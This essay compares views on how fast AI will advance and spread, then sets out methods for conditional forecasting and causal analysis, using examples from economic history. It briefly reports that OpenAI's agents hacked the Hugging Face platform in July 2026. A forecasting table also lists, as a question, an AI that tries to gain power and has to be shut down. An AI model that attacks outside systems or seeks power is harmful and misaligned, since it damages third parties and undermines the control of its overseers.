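A hypothetical example shows why the last stage matters so much. Suppose a use of AI takes two years to invent, two to turn into a product, three for people to learn and ten for organisations to adapt to, for a total of 17 years. If AI research becomes ten times faster, invention takes about ten weeks, but the total is still more than 15 years. To cut the total to five years, AI would have to help firms reorganise and governments pass laws faster.

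Electricity followed this pattern. Narayanan and Kapoor cite the economic historian Paul David, who found that productivity gains took nearly 40 years to appear after Edison opened his first power station. Factory owners gained little from replacing a steam engine with an electric motor. The large gains came once they redesigned whole factories around production lines.

Much of the evidence on AI is about the difference between having access to a tool and relying on it. In August 2024, about 40% of American adults used generative AI, but it took up only 0.5–3.5% of working hours, according to Narayanan's *AI as Normal Technology* slides. A guide to the argument that he and Kapoor published in September 2025 noted that nearly a year after ChatGPT first offered "thinking" models, which reason at length before they answer, fewer than 1% of its users chose them on a given day. Most American doctors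 reported using AI, but often to transcribe notes. About 12% asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, up from 11% the year before.

These figures show that early use was shallow, but they can't show that it would stay shallow, since they cover only the first two or three years of a technology that has improved a great deal since. OpenAI removed one barrier in August 2025, when GPT-5 began to choose automatically between fast and thinking modes, and use of the thinking models rose sharply within weeks. Old institutions can change far more slowly than users' habits. Narayanan and Kapoor give the example of air traffic control, which still relies on mid-twentieth-century technology despite the obvious drawbacks.

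The slow-diffusion view is almost the opposite of Mechanize's on how much choice people have about AI. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that because AI has its effects when people use it, firms, professions and governments have many chances to shape those effects. When AI forecasters asked them what the world would look like in 2027, Narayanan and Kapoor answered that it would be much like 2025. They declined to give a scenario for 2035 or 2045, saying that human choices could lead to radically different futures. They also expect AI to have profound effects eventually. Someone who accepts all of this can leave AI out of many economic forecasts for the next few years, but not out of a forecast for 2050.

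### Erdil's case for a slower arrival

Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI's effects to be slow even if the technology advances quickly. Some months before co-writing the Mechanize essay, Ege Erdil argued that AI would also advance more slowly than most AI forecasters believed. In *The case for multi-decade AI timelines*, written for the research group Epoch AI, Erdil (2025) put the median date for the full automation of remote work about 20 years away, with a 30% chance of it happening within ten.

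He began with the size of the market. Jobs that people can do from home account for 46% of American wages, or about $7.4 trillion a year. Scaling that up to the world, and adjusting for poorer countries having fewer such jobs, gives about $20 trillion. Nvidia's revenue would reach that level in seven or eight years if it kept growing at its recent percentage rate.

Erdil didn't expect Nvidia's revenue to keep growing at the same percentage rate. Since early 2023, its annual revenue had risen by about $20 billion every quarter, so the percentage rate was falling. At that pace, revenue would take some 250 years to reach $20 trillion, which he thought far too pessimistic. He preferred a middle path on which the growth rate falls by about 30% each time revenue doubles. If the first doubling took a year, the fifth would take just over four years. Internet companies' growth slowed in a similar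 way. Their revenue doubled every year in the 1990s, from under $1 billion to $800 billion, but after inflation it has doubled at most twice since 2000.

Revenue is a rough guide to automation, because it measures what companies spend on chips. An investment bubble would raise it, and a crash would lower it, without any change in what AI can do. But Erdil also argued from computing power, assuming that AI would at first need at least as much computation as the human brains it replaced. By his figures, all of Nvidia's data-centre chips at the end of 2024 matched about four million brains. If chips keep getting cheaper at the usual rate and the world spends $10 trillion a year on them, in 20 years they would match the brains of about ten times the human population.

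That $10 trillion is nearly a tenth of the world's present annual output. On Erdil's account, AI progress therefore depends on a huge flow of money from an economy that AI has not yet transformed, and so on credit, trade and political stability. He doubted that AI could escape this dependence by improving its own software, since AI research also needs experiments and data. He put the chance of a tenfold acceleration within a decade without much more computing power at 10%, and admitted that his arguments against it were "not very strong".

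One reader who reposted the essay concluded that political modelling, for example of whether the American economy will stay stable, matters much more than AI forecasters tend to recognise. Erdil's median supports this, because it leaves time for political changes that someone who expects advanced AI within three years can nearly ignore. At a steady 0.8% a year, the lower of the two rates for great-power war given earlier, the chance of at least one such war is about 2% over three years and 15% over 20. The United States will also hold five presidential elections between 2025 and 2045.

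However, Erdil's 30% chance by 2035 is already a serious risk for any forecast for that year that leaves AI out. He also expected explosive growth once AI had automated much of the economy. *Summary of Epoch's AI timelines podcast* gives his median date for American growth above 5% a year as between 2055 and 2060. So he expected the wider economy to govern AI for a few decades and AI to transform the economy after that.

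### How the slow-diffusion view fares after 2026

AI systems improved quickly in 2026. In May, Google reported that a few dozen of its AI agents had built an operating system for $916.92. Kapoor, Narayanan and their colleagues were sceptical of the details because the "single prompt" behind it ran to many thousands of lines, and Google released neither the code nor the logs, so nobody could check whether the agents had copied existing work. But they accepted the mounting evidence that agents can work on certain tasks for very long periods without getting stuck. FutureSearch's *How long until AI automates all cognitive labor?* tracks prominent researchers' forecasts, and everyone in it who changed their date between January and April 2026 moved it earlier.

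This counts against Erdil more than against Narayanan and Kapoor. His timeline rested partly on the difficulty of automating a researcher's job, and AI already does part of that job. His argument may still hold, because much work is messier than programming. According to 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, the gap between tidy and messy tasks is among the four biggest open questions in forecasting AGI, and models still struggled with complex real-world tasks.

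Narayanan and Kapoor had said in advance that new capabilities wouldn't change their minds. When GPT-5 disappointed many people in 2025 and interest in their essay surged, they told new sympathisers they had misunderstood it, because the argument never depended on capabilities ceasing to improve. By the same logic, a breakthrough shouldn't count against it, which is consistent but shields the theory from the evidence that arrives fastest. They had also claimed that researchers were nowhere close to AI that improves itself, which now looks overconfident. They reply that self-improvement wouldn't remove the limits outside AI systems, but concede in a footnote that it would make their whole thesis more likely to be wrong.

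Only the later stages can provide a real test, and the results there are mixed. In May, Thompson (2026) discussed Kapoor and Narayanan's argument in *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate* and, by their account, agreed with them about jobs. American growth was average, unemployment was below 5%, and employment and wages were rising even in some occupations that had seemed easy to automate. In August, the Stanford Digital Economy Lab (2026) reported that a gap in employment linked to AI exposure had kept widening through the middle of the year. Interest rates, remote work and the troubles of technology firms did not seem enough to explain the gap, but the researchers could not say definitively that AI was the cause.

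Ordinary growth figures are weak evidence that AI will diffuse slowly, because the rival view predicts them too. In the worked example based on Kremer's model, growth stays below 5% for the first 18 years. *AI is not normal technology* makes the related objection that AI's effects may well be gradual at first, but this wouldn't show that AI resembles earlier technologies.

Scott Alexander set out the fullest reply in AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, which disputes six of Narayanan and Kapoor's claims, beginning with slow diffusion. He also co-wrote *AI 2027*, a scenario in which a company develops superhuman AI in relative isolation. Second Thoughts' *Lab vs. Life* points out that the decisive progress in this scenario happens inside a laboratory, whereas Narayanan and Kapoor think progress needs repeated feedback from real use. If Alexander is right, slow diffusion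 hardly matters until very late, because the first important user of the AI is the company that made it.

AI companies adopt their own systems quickly. They have few old procedures to protect and don't need a new law before they change how they work. Slow adoption by hospitals and courts would do little to stop these companies from using AI to build better AI, although it could still deprive them of the revenue that funds this work.

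Attackers can also skip the slow stages of adoption. Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge that a criminal doesn't have to reorganise a company before using AI to cause harm, so they rest their case about misuse on a separate argument, that societies can strengthen their defences. Thompson disagrees with them on this point. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, which did not have to adopt any technology to become a victim. The slow-diffusion view could therefore be right about productivity in 2028 without helping to predict cybercrime that year.

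## The view that other forecasts should be made and scored apart from AI

A forecaster who can't decide how fast AI will advance or spread can still forecast war, energy use or growth by assuming that AI does not become transformative. The forecaster separately estimates the chance that it does, or uses someone else's estimate, and then combines that estimate with the original forecast. People who favour this method may well think that AI matters enormously, but they claim that mixing the two questions from the start produces worse answers to both.

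### The case for separation

Forecasting AI takes different knowledge from forecasting other trends. A historian of war can compare cases from several centuries, and an energy analyst knows how long it takes to connect a power station to the grid, but neither skill helps much in judging when AI will automate research. Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, point out that debates about AI and the economy often merge three separate questions: how capable AI will become, how that would affect growth and jobs, and how governments should respond. They put these questions separately to 69 economists, 52 AI experts, 401 members of the public and 38 *superforecasters*, people with a record of unusually accurate forecasts.

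The economists disagreed far more about AI's effects than about its pace. Disagreement about growth within a given AI scenario made up 16% of the variance in their forecasts for 2030, while disagreement about which scenario would happen made up only 0.3%. A better forecast of AI progress would therefore settle little of their dispute about growth. Some of the 16% may reflect disagreement about AI itself, though, because two economists who both assumed rapid progress could have had different systems in mind.

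Separate forecasts also make it easier to spot weak arguments that rely on an assumption about AI. Suppose an analyst predicts that China will attack Taiwan by 2032 because AGI is near and China can't let the United States get it first. This may persuade readers who expect AGI soon, but it doesn't address whether China's leaders expect it soon, whether an invasion would keep the United States from getting it first, or whether China's army could cross the strait. An analyst who has to give separate probabilities with and without transformative AI must explain the difference.

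A forecaster who is wrong about AI may be right about everything else, and an overall score doesn't separate the two. Suppose two forecasters agree that the chance of a certain war by 2040 is 10% without transformative AI and 20% with it. One thinks such AI is 90% likely by then and the other 10%, so their overall forecasts of war are 19% and 11%. If neither the AI nor the war arrives, their *Brier scores*, which square the gap between forecast and outcome so that lower is better, are 0.036 and 0.012. The first forecaster looks three times worse at predicting war, even though both gave the same chances of war with and without AI. If their no-AI forecasts are scored separately, both get 0.010, and the first forecaster's mistake about AI counts only in the score for the AI forecast.

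The drawback is that only one of the two conditions ever comes true. If transformative AI doesn't arrive, nobody can check the 20%.

### GDP per capita in 2050 as an AI-free baseline

Projections of GDP per capita in 2050 are an example of a baseline that openly leaves out transformative AI. The figures below, adjusted for price differences between countries, come from a set that draws on growth models by PwC, Gapminder and Goldman Sachs.

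| Country | 2020 | 2050 |
|---|---|---|
| United States | $60,000 | $88,000 |
| China | $19,000 | $43,000 |
| India | $8,000 | $26,000 |
| Nigeria | $6,000 | $11,000 |

The person who compiled the projections claimed only that this future would already be very different from the present, not that it was more likely than one with an AI boom. China's output per person, for example, would be about what France's was in 2020. Readers can use the projections whatever they think about AI. Someone who expects transformative AI in 2045 can still learn roughly how rich the countries developing it would be by then, and someone who expects it in 2100 can use the 2050 column almost unchanged.

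The compiler also called the projections a soft lower bound on how much the world could change, which is too generous. They assume no new cold war or other catastrophe, and a world without transformative AI could easily have one. It could also have a crash in AI investment. The projections are therefore more optimistic than a forecast for a world without transformative AI, which has to average over all such futures, including the bad ones. If a quarter of those futures contained a shock that left China's output per person 20% lower, the average would be about $41,000 instead of $43,000.

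### How to combine the forecasts

Let p be the chance of transformative AI within the period. Let q<sub>1</sub> be the chance of some other event if such AI arrives and q<sub>0</sub> the chance of that event if it doesn't. The full forecast is

p × q<sub>1</sub> + (1 − p) × q<sub>0</sub>.

This is the *law of total probability*, which Dai, Piao and colleagues (2026), in *CruxBench*, also use to connect a forecast with an event that might change it. A forecaster who uses q<sub>0</sub> alone is wrong by the difference between the full forecast and q<sub>0</sub>, which is

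p × (q<sub>1</sub> − q<sub>0</sub>).

All the numbers in this table are invented.

| Event | p | q<sub>0</sub> | q<sub>1</sub> | Full forecast | Full forecast minus q<sub>0</sub> |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A certain war by 2040 | 0.3 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.13 | 0.03 |
| The same war, with transformative AI very unlikely | 0.03 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.103 | 0.003 |
| A certain election takes place on time | 0.5 | 0.98 | 0.96 | 0.97 | −0.01 |
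| World output grows by over 10% in some year before 2060 | 0.5 | 0.01 | 0.40 | 0.205 | 0.195 |

In the first row, transformative AI doubles the chance of war, but ignoring it lowers the forecast by only three percentage points, because such AI is fairly unlikely and war remains unlikely even with it. In the last row, the forecast without transformative AI is 1% and the full forecast is over 20%. The 1% would be far too low as a complete forecast, even if it were a perfect estimate for a world without transformative AI.

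Separation is therefore safe when p is small or q<sub>1</sub> is close to q<sub>0</sub>, because the error can never be larger than p or the gap between q<sub>1</sub> and q<sub>0</sub>. But an error of three percentage points matters far more for an event with a 0.1% chance than for one with a 10% chance, so forecasts of rare disasters need a stricter test. The two conditional chances can also be close because AI's effects offset each other. If AI caused some wars and prevented about as many others, a forecast that ignored it would predict the right number of wars but misidentify their causes.

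The same arithmetic works with more than two scenarios and with quantities such as growth rates. Karger and colleagues' economists gave these answers for the United States:

| AI progress by 2030 | Average probability | Median forecast of annual growth, 2025–2029 |
|---|---|---|
| Slow | 38.6% | 2.0% |
| Moderate | 47.4% | 2.6% |
| Rapid | 14.0% | 3.3% |

Weighting each growth rate by its probability gives 2.47%, almost the same as the median economist's single overall forecast of 2.5%. This is only a rough check, because medians don't have to combine this way and the researchers had asked people to reconsider inconsistent answers. Leaving out the rapid scenario and rescaling the other two probabilities would lower the result by about 0.14 points, to 2.33%. If these economists are right, ignoring rapid AI progress makes little difference to a forecast of growth to 2030. Assuming slow progress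 would lower the forecast more, by about half a point. Eight of the nine government and private forecasts that Karger and colleagues used for comparison were between 1.9% and 2.1%, close to the economists' slow scenario.

Leaving AI out of a forecast can distort the range of outcomes more than the average. The researchers calculated from the economists' answers that the standard deviation for growth in 2030 was 1.36 points under slow or moderate AI progress and 1.98 under rapid progress. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, a summary of the same survey, reports that economists' 80% range for growth in 2050 under rapid progress was 1% to 7%. Output doubles in about 70 years at 1% annual growth and in about ten at 7%. Anyone planning for bad or extreme outcomes therefore needs the forecast that includes AI, even when including it barely changes the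 central estimate.

### Conditional trees

The formula doesn't tell a forecaster which events are worth conditioning on. McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024), in *Conditional Trees*, tested a method for finding them at the Forecasting Research Institute. They used it on the chance that AI causes human extinction by 2100, and it works as follows:

1. An interviewer asks an expert for the chance of the distant outcome.
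2. The expert suggests events that could happen by a nearer date, such as 2030, and that would raise this estimate a lot. Each should be at least 10% likely. The expert then picks the best one.
3. The expert says what the estimate would become if that event happened, then repeats the exercise for later dates such as 2050 and 2070. The result is a branching chain of events, or *conditional tree*.
4. Question writers turn each event into a forecasting question with exact criteria, so that nobody can later dispute whether it happened.
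5. Forecasters estimate the chance of each event, and the chance of the distant outcome if the event occurs.

Interviews with 21 experts and three superforecasters, each lasting about an hour, produced 75 questions. The researchers scored a selection of them by their *value of information*, which is how much uncertainty about the distant outcome the answer would remove on average. A standard measure of uncertainty about an event with probability x is

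H(x) = −x log<sub>2</sub> x − (1 − x) log<sub>2</sub>(1 − x).

This is zero when the event is certain or impossible and highest when its chance is 50%. If f is the full forecast, the value of learning whether the intermediate event happens is

H(f) − p × H(q<sub>1</sub>) − (1 − p) × H(q<sub>0</sub>),

where p is now the chance of the intermediate event. Dividing by H(f) gives the share of the uncertainty that the answer would remove. In the invented examples above, learning whether transformative AI arrives would remove about 2% of the uncertainty about the war in the first row, but 28% of the uncertainty about growth above 10%.

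A forecaster can't always safely ignore an event just because its question scores low. If transformative AI were 95% likely, learning that it had arrived would add little information, so the question would score low. But a forecast of the first war that assumed no such AI would be wrong by 9.5 percentage points.

The table gives average scores for some of the questions. Eight superforecasters and eleven experts answered them, though each expert saw only some of the questions. On average, the superforecasters put the risk of extinction from AI at 0.25% and the experts put it at 17%.

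| Event | Share of uncertainty removed, superforecasters | Share of uncertainty removed, experts |
|---|---|---|
| By 2050, AI kills over a million people without anyone intending it, and the world's response does little to prevent a repeat | 6.3% | Not asked |
| By 2030, AI systems stop many people from voting, moving freely or using their money | 3.6% | 1.3% |
| Revenue from deep learning, the method behind modern AI, doubles every two years until 2030 | 1.7% | 0.6% |
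| By 2050, developers have to shut down an expensive AI that has tried to gain power | 1.6% | 3.0% |
| By 2030, rival states or companies are spending heavily on AI and none dominates | 0.3% | 0.4% |
| AI matches human intelligence before 2040 | 0.1% | 4.2% |
| By 2070, no AI is both highly capable and reliably in line with human intentions | 0.4% | 14.7% |

The superforecasters mostly expected to change their minds after visible harm, while the experts gave more weight to what AI could do and whether people could control it. Both groups thought they would learn little about extinction from a race between states or companies, but they might still learn more about war from one. Testing this would require repeating the exercise with war as the distant outcome. McCaslin and colleagues suggest trying the method on subjects such as nuclear policy.

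The method found better questions than the ones people already liked to forecast. Among superforecasters, its questions about events by 2030 scored on average nine times as high as popular AI questions on two forecasting websites. The ranking within the table is much less reliable. The high score for AI systems that stop people voting or moving came mainly from one superforecaster, who gave the event a 0.5% chance but said it would raise the risk of extinction from 0.1% to 10%. Multiplying 0.5% by 10% gives 0.05%, so the event accounted for half of that person's 0.1% estimate of extinction risk, and leaving it out would be a serious mistake even though p is tiny.

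These scores measure how much people expect to change their minds, but people may not change them as expected. Metaculus' *Conditional Trees* (2024) opened ten questions to public forecasting, but the answers to the earliest questions in the study will not be known until about 2030. Dai and colleagues ran a quicker test using real price changes on a prediction market, where people bet on events. They gave eight AI models 293 questions and asked them to name, for each one, an event that would be settled within a given 30 days and would shift the odds. They compared the average price in the 24 hours before each event was settled with the average in the 24 hours after. The three best models, which date from early 2026, only narrowly beat a baseline with random timing. Human experts might do better, but if it is this hard to predict what will change a forecast within a month, conditional trees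 that reach to 2070 deserve caution.

### Unfamiliar conditions, vague terms and AI in the baseline

To estimate q<sub>1</sub>, forecasters have to imagine a world that nobody has seen. McCaslin and colleagues say they don't know whether people are accurate at conditional forecasts, and many of their participants first gave answers that contradicted each other. For example, someone who thinks an event is 20% likely, and that it would bring a 10% risk of extinction, can't put the total risk at 1%, because the event alone contributes 2%. Karger and colleagues excluded between 11% and 21% of economists' answers, depending on the question, from their analysis of variance because the implied probabilities were inconsistent. Their method of fitting curves to the answers may have caused some of the inconsistency.

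Checks can catch contradictions, and both teams asked people to revise inconsistent answers, but a consistent forecast can still be wrong. A better reply is that any single forecast for 2050 already assumes something about transformative AI, so avoiding the question doesn't help. A forecaster who has no idea what q<sub>1</sub> is can still work out how much that matters. If p is 0.03 and q<sub>0</sub> is 0.10, the full forecast must lie between 0.097 and 0.127 whatever q<sub>1</sub> is. If p is 0.3, the range is 0.07 to 0.37, and the forecaster can't avoid thinking about AI.

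In extreme cases the question may stop making sense. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that, among the respondents who expected the fastest growth, some doubted that American GDP would still be a relevant measure after rapid AI progress, and others thought that the United States might no longer exist. No value of q<sub>1</sub> solves this problem, so the forecaster has to choose an outcome that would still be meaningful, such as how many people are alive.

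"No transformative AI" is also vague. People may take it to mean that AI stops improving tomorrow, or that it does most office work but hasn't yet transformed the economy. Karger and colleagues dealt with this by describing what AI could do in each scenario. In the slow one, it can handle half of all freelance software jobs that take an experienced person a day, and it can unload dishwashers in some homes. An ability counts only if AI is as cheap and reliable as a human. Respondents had to judge for themselves how quickly people would use it.

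Such definitions make forecasts easier to compare, but they group abilities that may develop separately. AI could reach the rapid scenario in software while staying in the slow one in robotics. Among respondents who departed from the descriptions, something like this was the most common expectation. An energy forecaster might therefore need separate conditions for data centres and robots.

A baseline fitted to recent data already includes some of the effects of AI investment. Karger and colleagues cite an estimate that Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle made capital expenditures of $448 billion in 2025, about 1.5% of American output. Not all of that was for AI or spent in the United States, but a forecast that extends growth from those years also extends part of an AI investment boom. Forecasters could use older data instead, as PwC's 2017 model necessarily did, but this would also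 leave out the pandemic and later trade disputes. Or they could keep the recent data and state that the baseline assumes AI spending continues at roughly its present pace.

Forecasters can also count AI twice. The economists' overall growth forecast of 2.5% already includes what they expect from AI. Someone who mistook it for q<sub>0</sub> and combined it with the economists' 14% chance of rapid progress would get 2.6% instead of the correct 2.5%. The mistake is small here only because the economists expected rapid AI progress to add less than one point to growth.

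Over short periods, AI spending can matter even when transformative AI doesn't. Dai and colleagues suggest, for example, that someone forecasting whether America will have a recession within two years ask whether investment in AI data centres will level off or shrink in the next six months. That forecaster could reasonably set the chance of transformative AI close to zero but would still need to forecast technology companies' spending.

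## How to tell causes of AI progress from its effects

Spending on AI and spending on arms have both risen in the 2020s. One might be causing the other, or something else might be causing both. Anyone who combines forecasts of AI and another trend needs to know which is true, because that determines what happens to the other trend if AI speeds up or stalls.

### Observing a variable and setting it

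Even a perfectly regular pattern doesn't show that one thing causes another. In *The Art and Science of Cause and Effect*, the computer scientist Judea Pearl (2009) gives the examples of a rooster that crows before every sunrise without making the sun rise, and a barometer reading that goes with rain without causing it. He also describes how the Victorian scientist Francis Galton discovered correlation in 1888 while comparing people's forearm lengths and head sizes. Each measurement helped to predict the other, and the relationship was equally strong in both directions. Galton attributed it partly to *common causes*, which are third factors that make two things vary together even though neither affects the other.

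Pearl (2018), in *Theoretical Impediments to Machine Learning With Seven Sparks from the Causal Revolution*, expresses the difference between observing a variable and setting it as two probabilities:

- P(y | x) is the chance of y when someone observes x.
- P(y | do(x)) is the chance of y when someone sets x, whatever would normally have caused it.

A shop owner can't tell what doubling prices tomorrow would do just from how much customers bought when prices were high. Prices may have been high then for a reason that no longer applies, such as a shortage.

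Rivalry between the United States and China could be a common cause of AI spending and arms spending, since each government fears falling behind in both. A causal graph has an arrow for each direct influence:

AI spending ← US–China rivalry → arms spending

In this graph, no arrow joins AI spending and arms spending, so neither affects the other, but they still rise together. Suppose that rivalry is intense in half of all years. In an intense year, each kind of spending has an 80% chance of being high, independently of the other. In a calm year, the chance is 20% for each, again independently. These invented numbers give the following results.

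| What the forecaster knows | Chance that arms spending is high |
|---|---|
| Nothing about AI spending | 50% |
| AI spending is high | 68% |
| AI spending is low | 32% |
| A credit crash has made AI spending low | 50% |

Low AI spending is normally a sign of calm relations, so it lowers the forecast for arms spending. But if a credit crash caused the low AI spending, it isn't evidence about rivalry, and the forecast should stay at 50%, assuming the crash doesn't affect arms budgets directly. Someone who mistook the correlation for a cause would wrongly lower the forecast to 32%.

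Pearl's formula for this kind of graph gets the right answer by averaging over the common cause:

P(y | do(x)) = Σ<sub>z</sub> P(y | x, z) × P(z)

Here x is the level of AI spending, y is high arms spending, and z is the state of rivalry, intense or calm. The formula weights each state by how often it occurs in all years, not just in years with that level of AI spending. The result is 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.5.

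The formula works only if the graph is right. This graph implies that AI and arms spending are unrelated among years with equally intense rivalry, and enough years of data could show that to be wrong. If the two turned out to be related, the data still wouldn't show which one affects the other. Armies might be buying autonomous drones, or defence ministries might be paying for AI research. Pearl points out that once arrows join all three variables, data on those variables can neither support nor refute the graph. Forecasters then have to choose the arrow's direction from what they know about how governments and companies set their budgets.

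A graph can also show that two things affect each other, as when rivalry and AI spending each raise the other, if it has separate variables for each year.

### Two tests for any trend

Two questions are enough to sort any trend X by its relationship to AI:

1. If X took a different course, how far would the forecast of AI progress move?
2. If AI progress stopped at today's level, how far would the forecast of X move?

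| | Stopping AI progress moves the forecast of X | Stopping AI progress hardly moves it |
|---|---|---|
| **Changing X moves the AI forecast** | Mutually dependent | Upstream of AI |
| **Changing X hardly moves the AI forecast** | Downstream of AI | Independent |

The answers depend on how large a change in X the forecaster imagines. AI progress would end if the world lost all its electricity, but almost no forecast needs to allow for that. A more useful comparison is between a low value of X, which the true value has a 10% chance of falling below, and a high value, which it has a 10% chance of exceeding.

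Both questions are about setting a variable, so whatever causes the change must not affect the outcome in any other way. If a treaty between the United States and China stopped AI progress, their rivalry might ease because of the treaty itself. In the second test, the forecaster therefore imagines that progress simply stops, while people keep using the AI they have and finding new uses for it. The forecaster should also decide whether people in this scenario know that progress has stopped. Companies are building many data centres for models that don't exist yet, and they would cancel some only if they knew those models weren't coming.

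How much a cause matters also depends on the length of the forecast. Suppose someone thinks AI has an 18% chance of being able to do all remote work by 2029, 30% by 2031, 78% by 2049 and 80% by 2051. A shock that delays AI by two years lowers the 2031 figure from 30% to 18%, but the 2051 figure only from 80% to 78%. Whatever caused the shock clearly influences AI progress in the five-year forecast but hardly matters in the 25-year one.

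### What America would have been like without railroads

The second test is to estimate what the world would be like without further AI progress. Economic historians have similarly tried for more than 60 years to estimate how much the United States would have lost without railroads, and their answers range from a small amount to an enormous one.

Many historians thought that railroads had made America's rapid growth possible. Between 1841 and 1850, railroad mileage rose by 160%, lumber production by 150% and pig iron production by 100%. Fogel (1962), in *A Quantitative Approach to the Study of Railroads in American Economic Growth*, objected that such figures showed only an association. Railroads had also taken most freight away from boats, but a small difference in cost could have caused that. If a Chicago wheat dealer made nine cents a bushel and rail transport saved two cents a bushel,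 the dealer's profit would rise by 22%, but the country as a whole would save only $3.3 million.

Fogel measured what he called the *social saving* of railroads, which was how much more it would have cost to send the Midwest's farm products to the East and South in 1890 without them. He kept the quantities, origins and destinations the same. Moving a ton one mile cost about 25 cents by horse-drawn wagon and less than a cent by rail, so if wagons had been the only alternative, the extra cost would have been more than a third of national output. But all the main Midwestern markets were on navigable water, and shipping by boat cost less per mile than shipping by rail. Because boats were slower, took longer routes, lost more cargo and couldn't use northern waterways in winter, Fogel added the cost of these drawbacks.

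Fogel published his full results in a 1964 book. In a review essay, the economic historian Lance Davis reports that railroads saved 0.6% of national output on long-distance farm shipments. They saved another 2.1% on local shipments, mostly because some farmland was too far from water to be worth using without railroads. The total was 2.7%. By Davis's account, Fogel concluded that without railroads Americans would have reached the average income of 1 January 1890 about three months later, by 31 March. New canals and better roads would have cut the local loss from 2.1% to about 1%.

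Fogel thought his method overstated the loss because it assumed that people in the imagined world would ship the same goods between the same places. They could instead have grown more food in the East or moved into other work.

Later economists tried to measure how railroads affected each county, but a new line in Iowa can change prices in Ohio, so there was no unaffected county to use for comparison. Donaldson and Hornbeck (2016), in *Railroads and American Economic Growth*, solved this problem by calculating each county's *market access*, which depends on the cheapest routes to all other counties. They then estimated how much land values rose when market access improved. Removing all railroads in 1890 would have cut the value of American farmland by 60%, and feasible new canals or better country roads would have prevented little of that loss. *Amplified Gains from Transportation Infrastructure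 Investments* (Hornbeck, 2025) puts the loss at 3.2% of output, not far from Fogel's figure.

Hornbeck and Rotemberg (2024), in *Growth Off the Rails*, got a much larger estimate by allowing more of the economy to adjust. On average, factories spent only about 80 cents on materials, labour and capital for each dollar of revenue. This suggests that many were too small, perhaps because they couldn't borrow enough or kept prices high. When railroads led such factories to expand, the extra output was worth more than it cost. With the 1890 population unchanged, productivity without railroads would have been 5.5% lower, on top of Fogel's 2.7% for extra transport costs. But many people in America in 1890 were immigrants, and fewer might have come to a poorer country. When Hornbeck and Rotemberg let the population shrink until workers were as well off as before, the loss was 27%. Extra canals would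 have reduced it only to 24%.

When a technology is removed, people and companies adjust, which can make the loss smaller or larger. If AI progress stopped, a software company might hire more programmers to make up for it. But investors might cancel power stations that would have served other customers, and engineers might not move to the places where companies had planned to build. Few of these adjustments would be complete within five years, but most would be within 25. Anyone estimating AI's contribution should therefore say what they assume can adjust and over what period.

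### Ageing as a cause of automation

*Demographics and Automation* (Acemoglu and Restrepo, 2021) found that the slow trend of population ageing leads countries to adopt more industrial robots. Middle-aged and younger people do most manual factory work. When a country has fewer of them relative to older workers, their labour becomes more expensive, and replacing them with machines becomes more profitable.

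The researchers compared countries' stocks of robots between 1993 and 2014. They measured ageing as the increase in the ratio of workers over 56 to those aged 21 to 55. An increase of 10 percentage points was associated with 1.6 more robots per thousand workers, more than half the average rise of three per thousand over the period. Ageing alone explained about 35% of the differences between countries in robot adoption. In 2014, Germany had 17.1 robots per thousand industrial workers and the United States had 8.4. The estimates suggest that this gap would have been half as large if the United States had had Germany's demographic trends.

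Robots might also affect ageing, for example if new technology leads young workers to move to another country. To deal with this, Acemoglu and Restrepo used past birth rates to predict how much each country would age, and used only that predicted ageing to explain robot adoption. Robots bought in 2010 could not have changed how many children people had in 1960. The results were very similar to those based on actual ageing.

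Birth rates could still have affected robot adoption in another way, such as through education, but the relationship held after the researchers accounted for changes in education and women's employment. They also found that ageing had no effect on the use of computers or manually operated machine tools. If ageing countries had simply been keener on all new technology, they should have bought more computers too.

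The study is about robots, and it found no effect on computers, which is a reason to doubt that ageing does much to speed up AI research. But modern AI can replace office workers in ways that the computers of the 1990s could not, so the effect might be different now. The 35% figure describes differences between countries, so it doesn't mean that a world without ageing would have 35% fewer robots. If every country aged at the same rate, ageing would explain none of those differences, even if it were the reason for half the world's robots.

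For most influences on AI, nothing as useful as past birth rates is available. The nearest substitute is a shock that begins for reasons unrelated to AI, such as the Iran war.

### Seven trends over 5 and 25 years

The table applies the two tests to forecasts for 2031 and 2051. The entries are judgements, and the ones marked "uncertain" could easily be wrong.

| Trend | Over 5 years | Over 25 years |
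|---|---|---|
| Supply of advanced chips | Mutually dependent | Mutually dependent |
| Electricity supply | Upstream | Mutually dependent (uncertain) |
| Credit | Mutually dependent | Downstream (uncertain) |
| Great-power rivalry | Upstream (uncertain) | Mutually dependent |
| Population ageing | Independent | Upstream (uncertain) |
| Climate | Independent | Downstream (uncertain) |
| Nuclear arsenals | Independent | Downstream (uncertain) |

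A forecaster can reasonably treat ageing, climate and nuclear arsenals as separate from AI over the next five years, but can't confidently treat any of the seven trends that way over 25 years.

Developers need chips to train models, try out ideas and serve customers, so a large cut in supply would soon slow AI progress. Chipmakers plan their factories around the demand they expect from AI. If progress stopped, today's models would still need chips to run, but chip buyers would have less reason to buy each new generation of chips.

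A trend can be essential to a technology without depending much on it. Railroads needed iron, but according to Davis, Fogel found that they accounted for only about 17% of the growth in American iron output in the years before the Civil War. In 1860, making stoves added as much value as making iron rails. Electricity and AI have a similar relationship over five years. Slow grid connections can delay data centres, although developers can avoid some delays by installing their own generators or building abroad. But data centres use a small share of the world's electricity, so stopping AI progress would barely change a forecast of world electricity demand for 2031. It could greatly change a forecast for northern Virginia, where many data centres are. If AI speeds up economic growth, it could also raise electricity demand everywhere by 2051.

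**Credit.** AI companies and their suppliers have raised large sums on the expectation of future profits. Spending on AI would fall quickly if investors lost confidence, which they probably would if AI progress stopped. Over 25 years, a single credit crisis would mostly delay AI progress, while faster growth from AI could change interest rates and how much people borrow. But if Erdil is right that AI will need trillions of dollars from the rest of the economy for decades, credit will also remain a cause of AI progress.

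Great-power rivalry can speed up AI through government money and urgency, or slow it through export controls and, at worst, a war over Taiwan. These effects partly cancel out, so the AI forecast might change little even if each effect is strong. Over five years, stopping AI progress would remove one source of tension but leave the disputes over Taiwan and trade. By 2051, AI could have changed military power enough to change the rivalry.

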